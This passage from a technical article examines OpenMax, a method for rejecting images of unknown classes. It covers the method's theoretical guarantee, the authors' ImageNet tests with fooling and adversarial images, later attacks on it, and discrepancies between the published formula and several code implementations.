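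The typical cat in the second worked example has logits of 10, 6, 2 and 1 and outlier scores of 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying its logits by 10 gives 100, 60, 20 and 10, which is a Euclidean distance of about 107 from the original logits. With cosine distance, the outlier scores don't change, so the revised "cat" logit is 95, the unknown activation is 32, and OpenMax accepts the input with near certainty. With Euclidean distance, both outlier scores would be close to 1. The "cat" logit would fall to about 0, the unknown activation would be about 130, and OpenMax would reject the input.

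With cosine distance, the region close to a class is a cone that widens without end, and a tighter limit on the angle makes it narrower but not bounded. Bendale and Boult add some Euclidean distance, so the combined distance grows without limit along the cone. In their tests, cosine distance alone was only marginally worse than the combination, which suggests that few of their test images lay far out along such a cone. The guarantee doesn't cover versions that use only cosine distance, including the one that van den Bergh and colleagues tested. They multiply the distance by a constant, which raises its maximum but leaves it bounded.

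### Activation vectors and images

Even a repaired theorem restricts only which activation vectors can get a known label. The network can still give an image of a teapot the same activation vector as an image of a cat, and the theorem doesn't prevent the teapot from then being labeled a cat.

The theorem on linear transformations cannot extend the guarantee back to the pixels, because most layers of a deep network are not linear. The step from the feature layer to the logit layer is linear apart from a constant, but even there the guarantee can weaken greatly. Bendale and Boult warn that a small, non-zero risk in the smaller space may correspond to a risk in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of lost dimensions. AlexNet goes from 4,096 features to 1,000 logits, so it loses at least 3,096 dimensions.

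Adversarial images have tiny changes, nearly invisible to a person, that make a network give the wrong label. They lie next to an ordinary training image in pixel space, so a limit on distance between images would not exclude them, but a limit on distance between activation vectors can if the change produces an unusual pattern of logits. Bendale and Boult expect OpenMax to miss an image of a hammerhead shark altered so that the network labels it a great white, because the two classes have similar patterns.

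Even within the space of activation vectors, the formal definition measures distance from the nearest training example, while OpenMax measures it from the class average. Suppose a class has two tight clusters of training examples, at 0 and 10 on a line, and the small balls around them have a radius of 1. The average, 5, is in open space, yet OpenMax gives an input there the lowest possible outlier score. If the decision depended on this distance alone, any threshold strict enough to reject 5 would also reject all the training examples. This could matter for varied classes, such as the baseballs on desks and in flight. Using several MAVs per class would reduce the problem.

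### Thresholds and frequencies

The borrowed theorem proves that a suitable threshold exists, but not that it is useful. For example, a system that rejects every input has no open space risk, because it never gives a known label in open space. Bendale and Boult say that at the zero-risk threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization ability", so the system may reject nearly all new examples of its known classes. The grid search they later proposed for OpenMax chooses parameters by F-measure on sample images, not to reach a particular level of open space risk.

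The theorem also does not show that the unknown probability matches the frequency of unknown inputs. If OpenMax gives each of 1,000 inputs an unknown probability of 0.7, the proof does not imply that about 700 of them belong to unknown classes. The true share depends on how often unknown inputs occur. Suppose a system rejects 80% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones. If half of all inputs are unknown, about 94% of the rejected inputs are unknown. If only 1% of all inputs are unknown, that share falls to about 14%, even though OpenMax gives each input the same probability in both cases.

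Before developing OpenMax, Bendale and Boult raised a related concern about softmax. They argued that Bayes' law and the law of total probability cannot be applied directly when some classes are unknown, so these laws cannot justify normalizing the scores. Adding an unknown output makes the OpenMax probabilities add up to 1, but it doesn't supply the missing information about unknown classes. Whether the probabilities match observed frequencies has to be measured.

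Other methods offer guarantees about how often they are right. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) builds sets of possible labels with statistical guarantees that hold for a finite sample. The standard guarantee of this kind is that the set contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, averaged over inputs. Open space risk instead compares volumes of space, regardless of how many inputs fall in them.

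Benchmarks often don't use the probability in the theorem. Bisgin and colleagues ignore the unknown probability in their evaluation, and van den Bergh and colleagues score each input by the revised probability of its top known class. Under that score, an input with probabilities of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.45 for "unknown" ranks the same as one with 0.5 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". The two probabilities are still related, because a known class with a probability of at least 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for "unknown". But a ranking by the top known class's probability is only indirect evidence about the unknown probability.

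## The authors' tests on ImageNet, fooling images and adversarial images

The formal argument does not establish how many unknown images OpenMax rejects in practice, or how many known ones it wrongly rejects. Bendale and Boult measured both together on a test set of 80,000 images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the same network with no rejection.

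### The test set

The network was a copy of AlexNet that came already trained with Caffe, a free software package. It had learned the 1,000 classes of ILSVRC 2012, the 2012 edition of the ImageNet competition, and it names about 57.1% of that edition's validation images correctly. Bendale and Boult chose it because it was open source and widely used. Their test set had three parts:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes. The competition's official test labels are not public, so researchers usually report results on the validation images.
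- 15,000 photographs from about 360 categories that were part of the 2010 competition but not the 2012 one. These are the natural unknown classes.
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class, from the collection of Nguyen and colleagues.

The settings were the ones given earlier: ten crops per image, a tail size η of 20 and an α of 10.

This was a large test for its time. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) complain in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* that most work on unknown classes uses small datasets with about ten known classes, and name the OpenMax paper as one of the few exceptions.

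### The size of the gain

The paper also gives the two gains as 4.3% and 12.3%, which are shares of all 80,000 images. The network with no rejection gives every unknown and fooling image a known label, so it can be right only on the 50,000 known images. If it gets 57.1% of those right, the reported gains imply roughly these totals:

| System | Images handled correctly | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
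| AlexNet with no rejection | 28,550 | 36% |
| Softmax with its best threshold | 34,950 | 44% |
| OpenMax | 38,400 | 48% |

A plain threshold on softmax therefore accounts for about 6,400 of the 9,847 images, or 65% of the improvement over the original network. OpenMax adds the other 35%, which puts it 4.3 points ahead of thresholded softmax. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, because with 80,000 images its standard error is at most about a quarter of a point. Giving softmax its best threshold also makes the comparison fairer, since a bad one would have exaggerated OpenMax's gain.

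Bendale and Boult do not report results for a version of OpenMax that keeps the distances but drops the Weibull curves, so it is harder to tell which part of the method accounts for the 3,450 extra images. Their result supports OpenMax as a whole, but a simpler rule based on the same distances might have done as well.

They also compared OpenMax with Scheirer's 1-vs-Set machine, which they used to refine linear classifiers trained on AlexNet's logits. The 1-vs-Set machine reached an F-measure of 0.407, against 0.595 for OpenMax.

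OpenMax beat the 1-vs-Set machine by a large margin, but the 1-vs-Set machine was a weak baseline that did worse than a system that never rejects anything. By the paper's way of counting, AlexNet with no rejection has about 28,550 true positives, 21,450 false positives and 30,000 false negatives, which gives an F-measure of about 0.53. In the 2015 version of the paper, Bendale and Boult put the 1-vs-Set comparison at the end of the supplement and called it "tangential". The comparison with thresholded softmax is much more informative.

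### Rejected known images in the F-measure

The paper's definition of the F-measure doesn't make clear how to count an image from a known class that the system rejects. Bendale and Boult define false positives as "incorrect classifications on the validation set". A rejected image could count as a false positive or be left out of the calculation.

Whether rejected known images count as false positives can determine whether a stricter threshold raises or lowers the F-measure. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 known images get the right label, 30 get a wrong one, and 20 unknown images get a known label, which gives an F-measure of 0.74. A stricter threshold might reject 20 of the mislabelled known images and 5 of the correctly labelled ones, but none of the unknown images. If the rejected known images count as false positives, there are 65 true positives, 35 false positives and 20 false negatives,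 and the F-measure falls to 0.70. If they are left out of the count, there are only 10 false positives, and the F-measure rises to 0.81 even though the system is no better at detecting unknown classes.

This matters for AlexNet because it mislabels more than 21,000 of the known images, more than there are natural unknown images or fooling images. Bendale and Boult observe that OpenMax often rejects known images that the network had misclassified, especially pictures with several objects. That is useful, but it is a different ability from recognizing an unknown class. The number of correctly handled images is easier to interpret, provided that rejecting a known image counts as an error.

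Palechor and colleagues criticize the F-measure more generally. They cite the OpenMax paper for a version with a separate threshold for each class, often tuned on the test set, that treats the unknown class like any other. Their complaint about separate thresholds doesn't fit the 2016 experiment, which used one threshold for all classes and pooled the counts over the whole test set. But their broader concern does apply, because the F-measure gives the same weight to accepting an unknown image and confusing two known classes, errors that can have very different consequences.

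A single score also doesn't show how much OpenMax lowers accuracy on known classes. Bendale and Boult describe the effect on the true classification rate as "modest" but give no figure for it. In one of their examples, softmax correctly labelled a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax rejected it as unknown.

### Fooling images and natural unknown classes

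Half of the 30,000 images that OpenMax should have rejected were fooling images. Bendale and Boult plot the two halves separately and report that OpenMax performs very well on fooling images. In the supplement, they call its rejection of fooling images "much stronger" than its rejection of natural unknown classes.

They don't report how much each half contributed to the total gain, and the totals aren't enough to work it out. The network with no rejection already accepts every known image, so the gain of 9,847 must come almost entirely from correct rejections. The 15,000 fooling images could account for all of those rejections, and for all of the 3,450 images by which OpenMax beat thresholded softmax, but an even split between the halves would also fit the totals.

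Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax consistently does better than softmax in the separate plots, which suggests some benefit on both halves. However, the plots compare the two methods at the same threshold, which favors OpenMax. Suppose softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and OpenMax moves some of that to the unknown class, leaving 0.35. At a threshold of 0.4, softmax accepts the image and OpenMax rejects it, whether or not it shows a cat. OpenMax can therefore reject more unknown images at a given threshold simply because it rejects more images of every kind. A fairer plot would compare the methods at thresholds where they accept the same number of known images. Bendale and Boult themselves call such accuracy plots "often problematic for open set testing" and rely on the F-measure for the overall comparison.

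The fooling images also put softmax at a disadvantage, because Nguyen and colleagues had searched for images with a high softmax probability, while nobody had searched for images with a high OpenMax probability. Their search used a version of AlexNet that, like the one in the OpenMax test, came with Caffe. Its accuracy was 57.4%, so it may have been a slightly different copy, but the two were at least closely related.

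How hard fooling images are to reject depends on how they were made. In the tests of Nguyen and colleagues, the network's median confidence was 21.59% on images that looked like static, although the evolutionary search found some with at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The median was 88.11% for images with regular patterns, and a third method, which follows the network's gradients, produced images with 99.99%. A threshold on softmax can reject much of the static but few of the gradient images. Bendale and Boult used images from both evolutionary search and gradients but do not give the proportions, so it is unclear how hard their images were to reject with softmax.

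Fooling images also work best on the network they were made for, or one very much like it. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same network from different random starting points, about 64% of the patterned images made for one copy got the same label from the other, but only about 6% got that label from both with at least 99% confidence. Roughly a fifth kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design.

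Another experiment suggests that fooling images are unusually easy unknown inputs for a method that looks beyond softmax confidence. Retraining on fooling images did not protect the networks that read handwritten digits, but it worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterned images as an extra class, and the median confidence that a new search for fooling images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 patterned images from another source into the new class, even though people could recognize what those images showed. It had apparently learned features that computer-made patterns share. An ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar animal or vehicle doesn't have these features. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten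 digits.

### One network and one set of unknown classes

In this experiment, OpenMax worked with 1,000 classes on AlexNet, a network that was not designed for it, and beat a well-chosen softmax threshold. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain would remain with another network. AlexNet dates from 2012 and mislabels more than 40% of the known images, so rejecting its mistakes is a large part of the task. OpenMax also depends on the level of the logits, so even a network with the same accuracy could give a different result. Later comparisons cover newer networks.

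The choice of unknown classes matters just as much. The 360 dropped categories include subway trains, which look much like the known class of streetcars, but an average over all 360 does not show how the results vary with similarity. Palechor and colleagues argue that nobody can judge where a method will work unless researchers make clear how similar the known and unknown classes are, so they built the three ImageNet tests that Bisgin and colleagues later used. In one, the known classes are dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart but easy to distinguish from something like a truck. In another, the known and unknown classes are both mixtures of animals, plants and objects from the same broad categories, so naming the known classes is easier and rejecting the unknown ones is harder.

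The 4.3% gain also depends on the mix of images in the test. If the test had contained only the known images and the natural unknown ones, the gain could have been much smaller or about the same. The 2016 paper does not report the gain for that narrower test, which a user who expects ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects needs.

### The parameter studies

In the supplement, Bendale and Boult varied the main settings of OpenMax one at a time. They tried tail sizes η of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50. A larger η made OpenMax reject more fooling images and natural images of unknown classes, but above 20 it also rejected so many images of known classes that the F-measure fell. Later studies chose other tail sizes.

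OpenMax revises the α top-ranked classes. Setting α to 10 gave a better F-measure than 5, and larger values brought almost no further gain. Bendale and Boult think the most likely reason is that classes below the tenth rank have very small logits, so revising them changes little. That can only be part of the explanation, because raising α from 10 to 20 also allows stronger revisions to the top ten classes. The rank factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95 for the second class and from 0.1 to 0.55 for the tenth, so the top ten can lose considerably more activation. If the results hardly changed, either the images that lost more activation were mostly ones OpenMax already rejected, or the images' outlier scores for the lower-ranked classes were low.

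The distance measure made little difference. Euclidean distance alone did about as well as Euclidean and cosine distance combined. OpenMax beat softmax with both of these and with cosine distance alone, so its advantage in this test does not seem to depend on a particular distance measure. The F-measure plots in the supplement run from about 0.53 to 0.60, so the settings differ by a few hundredths.

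### Sample unknown images in the tuning

Bendale and Boult say they tuned the parameters on data outside the test set. They did not adjust the threshold to the fooling images, so those images are a stricter test in one respect.

The OpenMax paper does not say which classes the outside images in its grid search came from. If they were other photographs from the same 360 categories used in the test, those categories were negative classes, and the test shows how OpenMax performs on kinds of object that had already influenced its settings. The effect is probably smaller than when a network trains on negative examples, because three parameters can store far less information than millions of weights. But a system in use may receive unknown inputs for which nobody had a representative sample.

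The paper and its supplement also describe the choice of η differently. In the paper, Bendale and Boult say they found the value of 20 by repeated estimates on a small set of held-out data. In the supplement, they report F-measures for "Open Set testing" with validation, fooling and natural unknown images, and say they chose 20 because it gave the best result. If those were the images in the final test, the choice favored OpenMax slightly. This bias could account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because the F-measure varied little between settings.

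### The hammerhead and the scuba diver

The paper's only evidence on adversarial images is a single example. AlexNet labeled an adversarial version of a hammerhead photograph "scuba diver". OpenMax rejected the image, giving the unknown class a probability of 0.49. When Bendale and Boult blurred the image slightly, OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. They suggest blurring as one way to recover a rejected image.

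The example is weaker evidence for OpenMax than it looks. Softmax gave "scuba diver" a probability of only 0.32, so a softmax threshold of 0.35 would also have rejected the image. An adversarial image with a softmax probability close to 1 would have been stronger evidence.

Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to reject most adversarial images whose target class is very different from the true one, as here, and to miss those with a similar target. They deliberately ran no systematic test and left adversarial images out of the experiments, because they knew of no meaningful way to choose the pairs of classes. Random pairs would mostly be distant and make OpenMax look good, while the most similar pairs would make it look bad. This is a reasonable objection to reporting a single success rate, but they could have reported results separately for near and distant targets. Despite the omission, the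 paper lists the rejection of "obvious errors from adversarial images" among the things its experiments analyze.

### Attacks aimed at OpenMax

A year later, Boult and two colleagues compared softmax and OpenMax on GoogLeNet, using the original OpenMax settings (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017, *Adversarial Robustness*). They started from eight photographs that both methods classified correctly, two patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. Softmax assigned known classes to the fooling and noise images, while OpenMax rejected all four.

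For each image, Rozsa and colleagues tried to make small changes that would turn it into every other known class, which meant about 1,000 attempts per image. One method aimed for a very high logit for the target class and low logits for all the others, as in a conventional attack on softmax. The other aimed for the target's mean activation vector (MAV). The table gives the average success rate over the twelve images, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

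| Aim of the attack | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| A high logit for the target class only | 99.8% (99.0–100%) | 79.9% (64.5–91.0%) |
| The MAV of the target class | 98.3% (95.0–100%) | 98.3% (94.7–100%) |

OpenMax gave more protection than softmax against the conventional attack. For a photograph of a marmot, the attack failed for about a third of the target classes with OpenMax but succeeded for all of them with softmax. This supports the idea that an image with one very high logit and no sensible pattern among the rest looks like an outlier. But the protection disappeared when the attack targeted the MAV. Rozsa and colleagues also scored how similar each altered image was to the original, with 1 meaning identical, and counted failed attempts as 0. On this measure, the two methods differed significantly under the conventional attack (p < 0.00001) but not under the attack on the MAV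 (p = 0.741).

The changes were tiny in both cases. For every photograph, the average similarity of the successful images was at least 0.988. In one example, OpenMax correctly classified a picture of a stingray with a probability of 92.2%, but classified it as a goldfish after an imperceptible change.

These results contradict the expectation that distance between classes would protect OpenMax. The targets included almost every known class, and nearly all could be reached, although most were very different from the original image. The MAV already contains the suitable scores for the 999 other classes that, as Bendale and Boult had argued, an attacker needs. The theorem on open space risk doesn't protect against the attack either, because the attack moves the activation vector toward the middle of the permitted region.

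The test used only twelve images, although each gave about 1,000 attempts. Rozsa and colleagues also left out the rejection threshold ε and took the class with the highest probability. The goldfish label had a probability of only 28.9%, so a moderate threshold would have rejected it. However, each attempt stopped as soon as the label changed, so continuing might have produced a higher probability.

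OpenMax at first rejected all four unrecognizable images, just as it had rejected many fooling images on AlexNet in the 2016 tests. After small changes to the images aimed at the MAV, it gave them the intended known label in 94.7% to 98.2% of attempts. OpenMax therefore succeeded on the earlier fooling images partly because they had been made to fool softmax.

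## Where the paper, the released code and later implementations differ

Bendale and Boult's printed formula for the revision weight contradicts their description of OpenMax, so a programmer who copies it gets a different method. Implementations also differ in the layer, the distance, the Weibull fit and the final score they use. Two results labelled "OpenMax" can therefore come from quite different calculations.

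### The printed formula

In the paper, the revision weight of the class ranked i-th is

ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · exp(−(‖x − τᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ).

The worked examples used ωᵢ = 1 − ((α + 1 − i)/α) · wᵢ instead, where wᵢ is the outlier score. The two versions differ in the Weibull term, the rank factor and the distance.

The Weibull cumulative probability w is 1 minus an exponential, so the exponential alone is 1 − w, which is close to 1 for a typical input and close to 0 for an outlier. The printed formula therefore removes activation from typical inputs and leaves outliers almost unchanged. Bendale and Boult write in the text that they scale the cumulative probability itself, which has the opposite effect.

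The rank factor printed in the paper, (α − i)/α, is zero for the class ranked α-th. OpenMax would then revise only α − 1 classes, and none when α = 1, although the paper defines α as the number of classes to revise.

The distance in the formula is also wrong. The text describes the distance between the input and the class's MAV, but the formula subtracts the Weibull shift τ from the input and leaves out the MAV. In the earlier example, the average cat has the logits 10, 2, 5 and 1, and τ is 2. Subtracting 2 from each logit gives a vector of length 8.6, so the most typical cat possible would get an outlier score of practically 1. The sensible reading is to measure the distance to the MAV first and then subtract τ from it.

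A programmer could easily replace τ with the MAV and forget the shift. With the cat curve (τ = 2, λ = 2, κ = 2), an input at a distance of 2 would then get an outlier score of 0.63 instead of the correct 0.

The next table applies each version of the formula to the two inputs from the worked example. The inputs have the same logits (10, 6, 2 and 1) but belong to different classifiers. All the calculations use the sensible reading of the distance and α = 2.

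| Version of the formula | Outlier | Typical cat |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | Cat (0.97) | Dog (0.56) |
| Weibull term corrected | Truck (0.54) | Cat (0.98) |
| Weibull term and rank factor corrected | Unknown (0.995) | Cat (0.995) |

The printed formula gives the wrong result for both inputs. It subtracts only 0.5 from the outlier's "cat" logit but 4.75 from the typical cat's, which leaves "dog" as the typical cat's highest logit. Correcting only the Weibull term fixes the result for the typical cat. The outlier's "cat" logit then falls from 10 to 5.5, just below the unchanged "truck" logit of 6, and the unknown class gets a probability of only 0.12.

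The paper's results show that the experiments did not use the printed Weibull term. For the fooling image described earlier, OpenMax lowered the probability of "hammerhead shark" from 0.98 to 0.00, but under the printed formula an image with high outlier scores would have kept a probability of about 0.98. Bendale and Boult also found that increasing the tail size η, which raises the outlier scores, made OpenMax reject more images, whereas the printed formula would have made it reject fewer.

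These results don't settle the choice of rank factor, because the two candidates are close when α = 10. For the top class, the printed factor is 0.9 and the corrected factor is 1. The difference grows as α shrinks. If the top logit is positive and OpenMax removes activation only from the top class, the unknown class scores higher than the top class when the rank factor times the outlier score exceeds 0.5. The outlier score must therefore exceed 0.5 with the corrected factor, while the threshold with the printed factor depends on α.

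| α | Top class's printed rank factor | Outlier score needed for the unknown class to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.5 | Impossible (a tie at 1) |
| 3 | 0.67 | Above 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Above 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.9 | Above 0.56 |

At α = 2, the printed factor prevents OpenMax from choosing "unknown" over a top class with a positive logit, even with a correct Weibull term. Only the threshold ε or a change of label can stop that class from being chosen. In practice, Bisgin and colleagues selected α = 2 for one of their nine networks and α = 3 for another.

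### The released code and its descendants

Bendale and Boult released their code in a repository called OSDN, which contains the OpenMax scripts and libMR, a library that fits the Weibull curves. The documentation gives the same layer, crops and η as the paper, and lists Euclidean distance, cosine distance or a combination as options. Bendale and Boult also supplied precomputed MAVs and distances for all 1,000 ImageNet classes because computing them took so long, so another researcher can check the Weibull fits without running AlexNet on the whole training set.

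Code that builds on this release gives clearer evidence for the rank factor. Hassen and Chan's *OpenNet* (2020), written for a paper on learning representations for open-set recognition, includes an OpenMax baseline that needs a copy of OSDN and calls its libMR. The baseline multiplies the outlier score by (α + 1 − i)/α and subtracts the result from 1, as in the worked examples. This version also fits the OpenMax paper's prose, so it is the best reading of the method.

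*OpenNet* also resolves an ambiguity in the ranking. The OpenMax paper's algorithm orders the classes with "argsort", which in NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work, lists the smallest value first. Taken literally, that would revise the scores of the least likely classes, so Hassen and Chan reverse the list.

But their code also differs from the paper by giving every known class outside the top α a logit of 0. It starts with a list of zeros and fills in only the revised logits of the top α classes, whereas the paper keeps the original logits of the other classes. In the earlier police van example, the paper's method predicts "ambulance", whose logit stays at 5.5 while the one for "police van" falls to 4.2. With α = 1, the *OpenNet* code sets the logit for "ambulance" to 0 and predicts "police van" with a probability of 0.88. The difference matters less at the code's default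 of α = 4, where a strong runner-up is usually among the revised classes.

### A different repair

Ryan Sfeila's *MeROS* (2024), a Python package based on OpenMax, uses a different rule from the paper's formula. Sfeila refers to "apparent inconsistencies/errors/typos" in the available versions of the paper and explains the choice of rule.

Sfeila's rule treats an input as unusual if its distance from the class centre is much larger or much smaller than the median. It computes the Weibull cumulative probability at the input's distance and at the distance equally far on the other side of the median. It then multiplies the difference between the two probabilities, which is zero for an input at the median, by the printed rank factor (α − i)/α to get the share of the class's logit that moves to the unknown class.

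One argument for this is that, in a space with many dimensions, the examples of a class can form a shell around their average, with hardly any near the centre. An input at the exact centre would then be atypical, although ordinary OpenMax gives it the lowest possible outlier score. On the other hand, it seems strange to penalize an input for not being a cat when its logits exactly match the average for cats.

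The rule also depends on fitting the curve to all of a class's distances, as *MeROS* describes, rather than only the tail. The cat curve from the example represents a tail, and its median is about 3.7. A typical cat at a distance of 1 has a cumulative probability of 0, and its mirror image across the median, at 6.3, has a cumulative probability of 0.99, so the difference is 0.99. The difference for the outlier at a distance of 5 is only 0.87, so the rule would penalize the typical cat more than the outlier.

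*MeROS* can also use several centres per class, which Bendale and Boult had left for future work. It groups each class's activation vectors into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest one. Sfeila reports that the changes helped in an audio recognition task but gives no figures. The package keeps the printed rank factor, so α = 2 can again reduce the top logit by at most half.

### The main implementations compared

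ecosyste.ms' listing of *vast* describes a package from the Vision and Security Technology Lab, the same laboratory that released OSDN. It includes OpenMax and a new version of libMR for graphics processors. Bisgin and colleagues used *vast* and call it the authors' original implementation, but it differs from the 2016 code in several respects. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch* documents another version, from a library of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

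| Implementation | Layer for distances | Distance | Weibull fitting | η and α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSDN, by Bendale and Boult | Logits, ten crops | Euclidean, cosine or both | libMR | 20 and 10 in the paper | Highest probability, with "unknown" as an extra class |
| *OpenNet* | Logits | Euclidean divided by 200, with or without cosine | libMR | 20 and 4 by default | Probability of the unknown class |
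| *vast*, as Bisgin and colleagues used it | Features | Cosine times a multiplier | New version of libMR | 250–1,000 and 2–10 after tuning | Probability of the top known class |
| PyTorch-OOD | Logits | Euclidean with a weight of 1.0 | libMR in an older version | 25 and 10 by default | Unknown activation |

No two rows agree on the score, and only OSDN and *OpenNet* agree on the distance and the way of fitting the curve.

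### Distances between features

Bisgin and colleagues write that the original OpenMax used deep features as its activation vectors, but according to the OSDN documentation, the vectors come from the logit layer. The confusion probably comes from the two meanings of "penultimate". The example files in OSDN contain both FC7 and FC8, so a user could try either.

The feature version of OpenMax measures distances between features but still uses the resulting outlier scores to revise the logits. Unlike the original method, it can therefore reject an unfamiliar animal that has the logits of a typical cat but unusual features.

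The reverse can also happen, because the last layer of the network discards some differences between features. A known input that is unusual only in those respects is typical in the logit version but unusual in the feature version. Which effect is larger depends on the network and the unknown classes.

Measuring distances between features instead of logits solves only part of the problem with the zero point of the logits. Adding a constant to every logit no longer changes the distances, even if the constant varies between inputs, but it still changes the unknown activation.

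### Weights and multipliers for the distance

Bendale and Boult describe their distance as a weighted combination of normalized Euclidean and cosine distance but don't give the weights. *OpenNet* divides the Euclidean distance by 200 and adds the cosine distance. The balance between the two then depends on the number of classes. If two activation vectors differ by 2 in every entry, the Euclidean distance is 63 with 1,000 classes and 6.3 with ten. Dividing by 200 gives about 0.32 and 0.03. Cosine distance doesn't grow with the number of classes in this way, so Euclidean distance can contribute much of the total on ImageNet and almost none of it on a ten-class problem.

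For the outlier in the worked example, the Euclidean part is 5/200, or 0.025, and the cosine part is about 0.09, so cosine distance makes up nearly four-fifths of the total. The proof does not cover cosine distance alone, so the formal guarantee is weaker in practice.

Bisgin and colleagues use the multiplier in *vast* to scale all the cosine distances by a factor between 1.5 and 2.3. If the factor applied equally to the training examples and to new inputs, it would normally have no effect, because the Weibull curve's adjustable shift and scale would compensate. The factor matters if it applies only when fitting the curve. This seems to be the case, since Bisgin and colleagues explain that the distances between training examples "need to be raised" to fit the validation and test data.

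Suppose a curve has a shift of 0, a scale of 0.2 and a shape of 2. A new input at a distance of 0.2 gets an outlier score of 0.63. Doubling the training distances doubles the scale to 0.4, and the same input gets only 0.22. Doubling the input's distance too brings the score back to 0.63. Someone who reads the description and multiplies both the training distances and the input's distance would see no benefit from tuning the multiplier, and would reject many more inputs than Bisgin and colleagues did with the same settings.

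Networks tend to place training images closer to the class average than new images of the same class, so a curve fitted to training distances makes ordinary new images look like outliers. The correction may be meant to offset this effect. The original OpenMax has no separate setting for it and can compensate only through η, α and ε.

### Differences between Weibull fits

libMR translates the distances before fitting, and it stores the translation so that it can score new inputs in the same way. Bendale and Boult warn that its fits differ slightly from those of other popular packages, such as MATLAB's wblfit function. That function estimates only a scale and a shape, so a user has to deal with the shift separately. ecosyste.ms carries a similar warning for *vast*, whose Weibull parameters may vary slightly from libMR's in certain cases.

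A small difference in the fit can change the decision only for an input near the boundary. Suppose the logits are 10, 2, 1 and 0, α is 1, and the input is 3.7 from the MAV. With the usual cat curve, the outlier score is 0.51, and OpenMax gives the unknown class a probability of 0.55 and rejects the input. If another library estimates the scale as 2.2 instead of 2, the score falls to 0.45, and OpenMax accepts the input as a cat with a probability of 0.71. At a distance of 5, the same change lowers the score only from 0.89 to 0.84, and OpenMax still clearly rejects the input.

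The effect could be larger in a test at a very low false positive rate, where the threshold depends on a few extreme inputs. None of these packages' descriptions include figures for how much the choice of library changes the results of such a test.

This has become more of a practical problem as the original software has aged. A comment calling libMR "broken" appears in an older version of a PyTorch-OOD file but not in the current one. saketd403's *CROSR*, a later version of the method of Yoshihashi and colleagues, takes its Weibull fitting and OpenMax scores from OSDN, and part of it runs only on Python 2.7. Programmers who want to use current software have a good reason to replace the fitting code, but doing so may change the results, even with the same η and α.

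### Tail sizes and α in later work

The original tail size, η = 20, applies to logits from AlexNet and a mixed distance. Bisgin and colleagues searched for new parameter values using cosine distance between features from ResNet-50, a newer image network. For each network, they tried 96 combinations of tail sizes from 10 to 1,000, four multipliers and four values of α. They used validation images from the known and negative classes to choose the combination with the highest sum of correct classification rates at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%.

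Bisgin and colleagues selected a tail size, multiplier and α on each of their three ImageNet tests for three training methods: ordinary training, training with an extra class for the negative examples, and the method described earlier that trains the network to output equal probabilities for these examples. Each cell of the table gives the selected tail size, multiplier and α.

| Known and unknown classes | Ordinary training | Extra class for negatives | Even probabilities for negatives |
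|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs; devices, vehicles and food | 1,000; 2.0; 10 | 1,000; 1.5; 5 | 500; 2.0; 10 |
| Some dogs; other four-legged animals | 1,000; 2.3; 10 | 750; 1.7; 5 | 500; 2.0; 3 |
| Mixed; the same broad categories | 750; 2.3; 5 | 1,000; 2.3; 2 | 250; 2.0; 10 |

Bisgin and colleagues see no clear trend in most of the settings and conclude that every new dataset or application needs its own tuning. But in all three tests, the network that learned even probabilities had the smallest tail size. Four of the nine networks had a tail size of 1,000, the largest available, so their best value may be higher.

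A tail of 1,000 would include 82% of the class's 1,224 correctly classified training images in the earlier example. The curve would then describe most of the class rather than its extremes, so a theorem about extreme values would no longer justify choosing a Weibull.

The outlier score, which is roughly the share of the tail that lies closer to the MAV than the input, also changes. With η = 20, a training image at the median distance gets a score near 0. With η = 1,000, 388 of the 1,000 distances in the tail are smaller than the median, so the score is about 0.39 and the top logit loses more than a third of its value. A multiplier of 2 counteracts this by making new inputs look closer to the MAV. Copying only the large tails or only the multipliers could therefore give much worse results than copying both.

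These values show that an η of 20 does not suit every setup, but it may still have been right for Bendale and Boult, whose network, layer, distance and selection measure were all different.

The best α also depends on the number of known classes. PyTorch-OOD defaults to 10, the value Bendale and Boult chose for 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with only ten classes, this default would revise the logits of all ten, including negative ones. The library's own CIFAR-10 example instead sets α to 5 and the weight of the Euclidean distance to 0.5.

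That choice can reverse a decision. Suppose the top logit is 9 and the other nine are −1, so the ten logits average zero. The outlier score is 0.7 for the top class and 1 for all the others.

| α | Revised top logit | Unknown activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.3 | Unknown (0.79) |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 | Top known class (0.56) |

OpenMax removes 6.3 from the top logit with both α = 5 and α = 10. Revising the negative logits then subtracts 2 from the unknown activation with α = 5 and 4.5 with α = 10. The larger α makes OpenMax accept the input, even though it sounds like a stricter setting.

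### The choice of classes to revise

OpenMax revises the classes with the highest logits. Bendale and Boult point out that this differs from looking for the nearest MAV, but at least one public implementation revises the α classes with the nearest centres instead.

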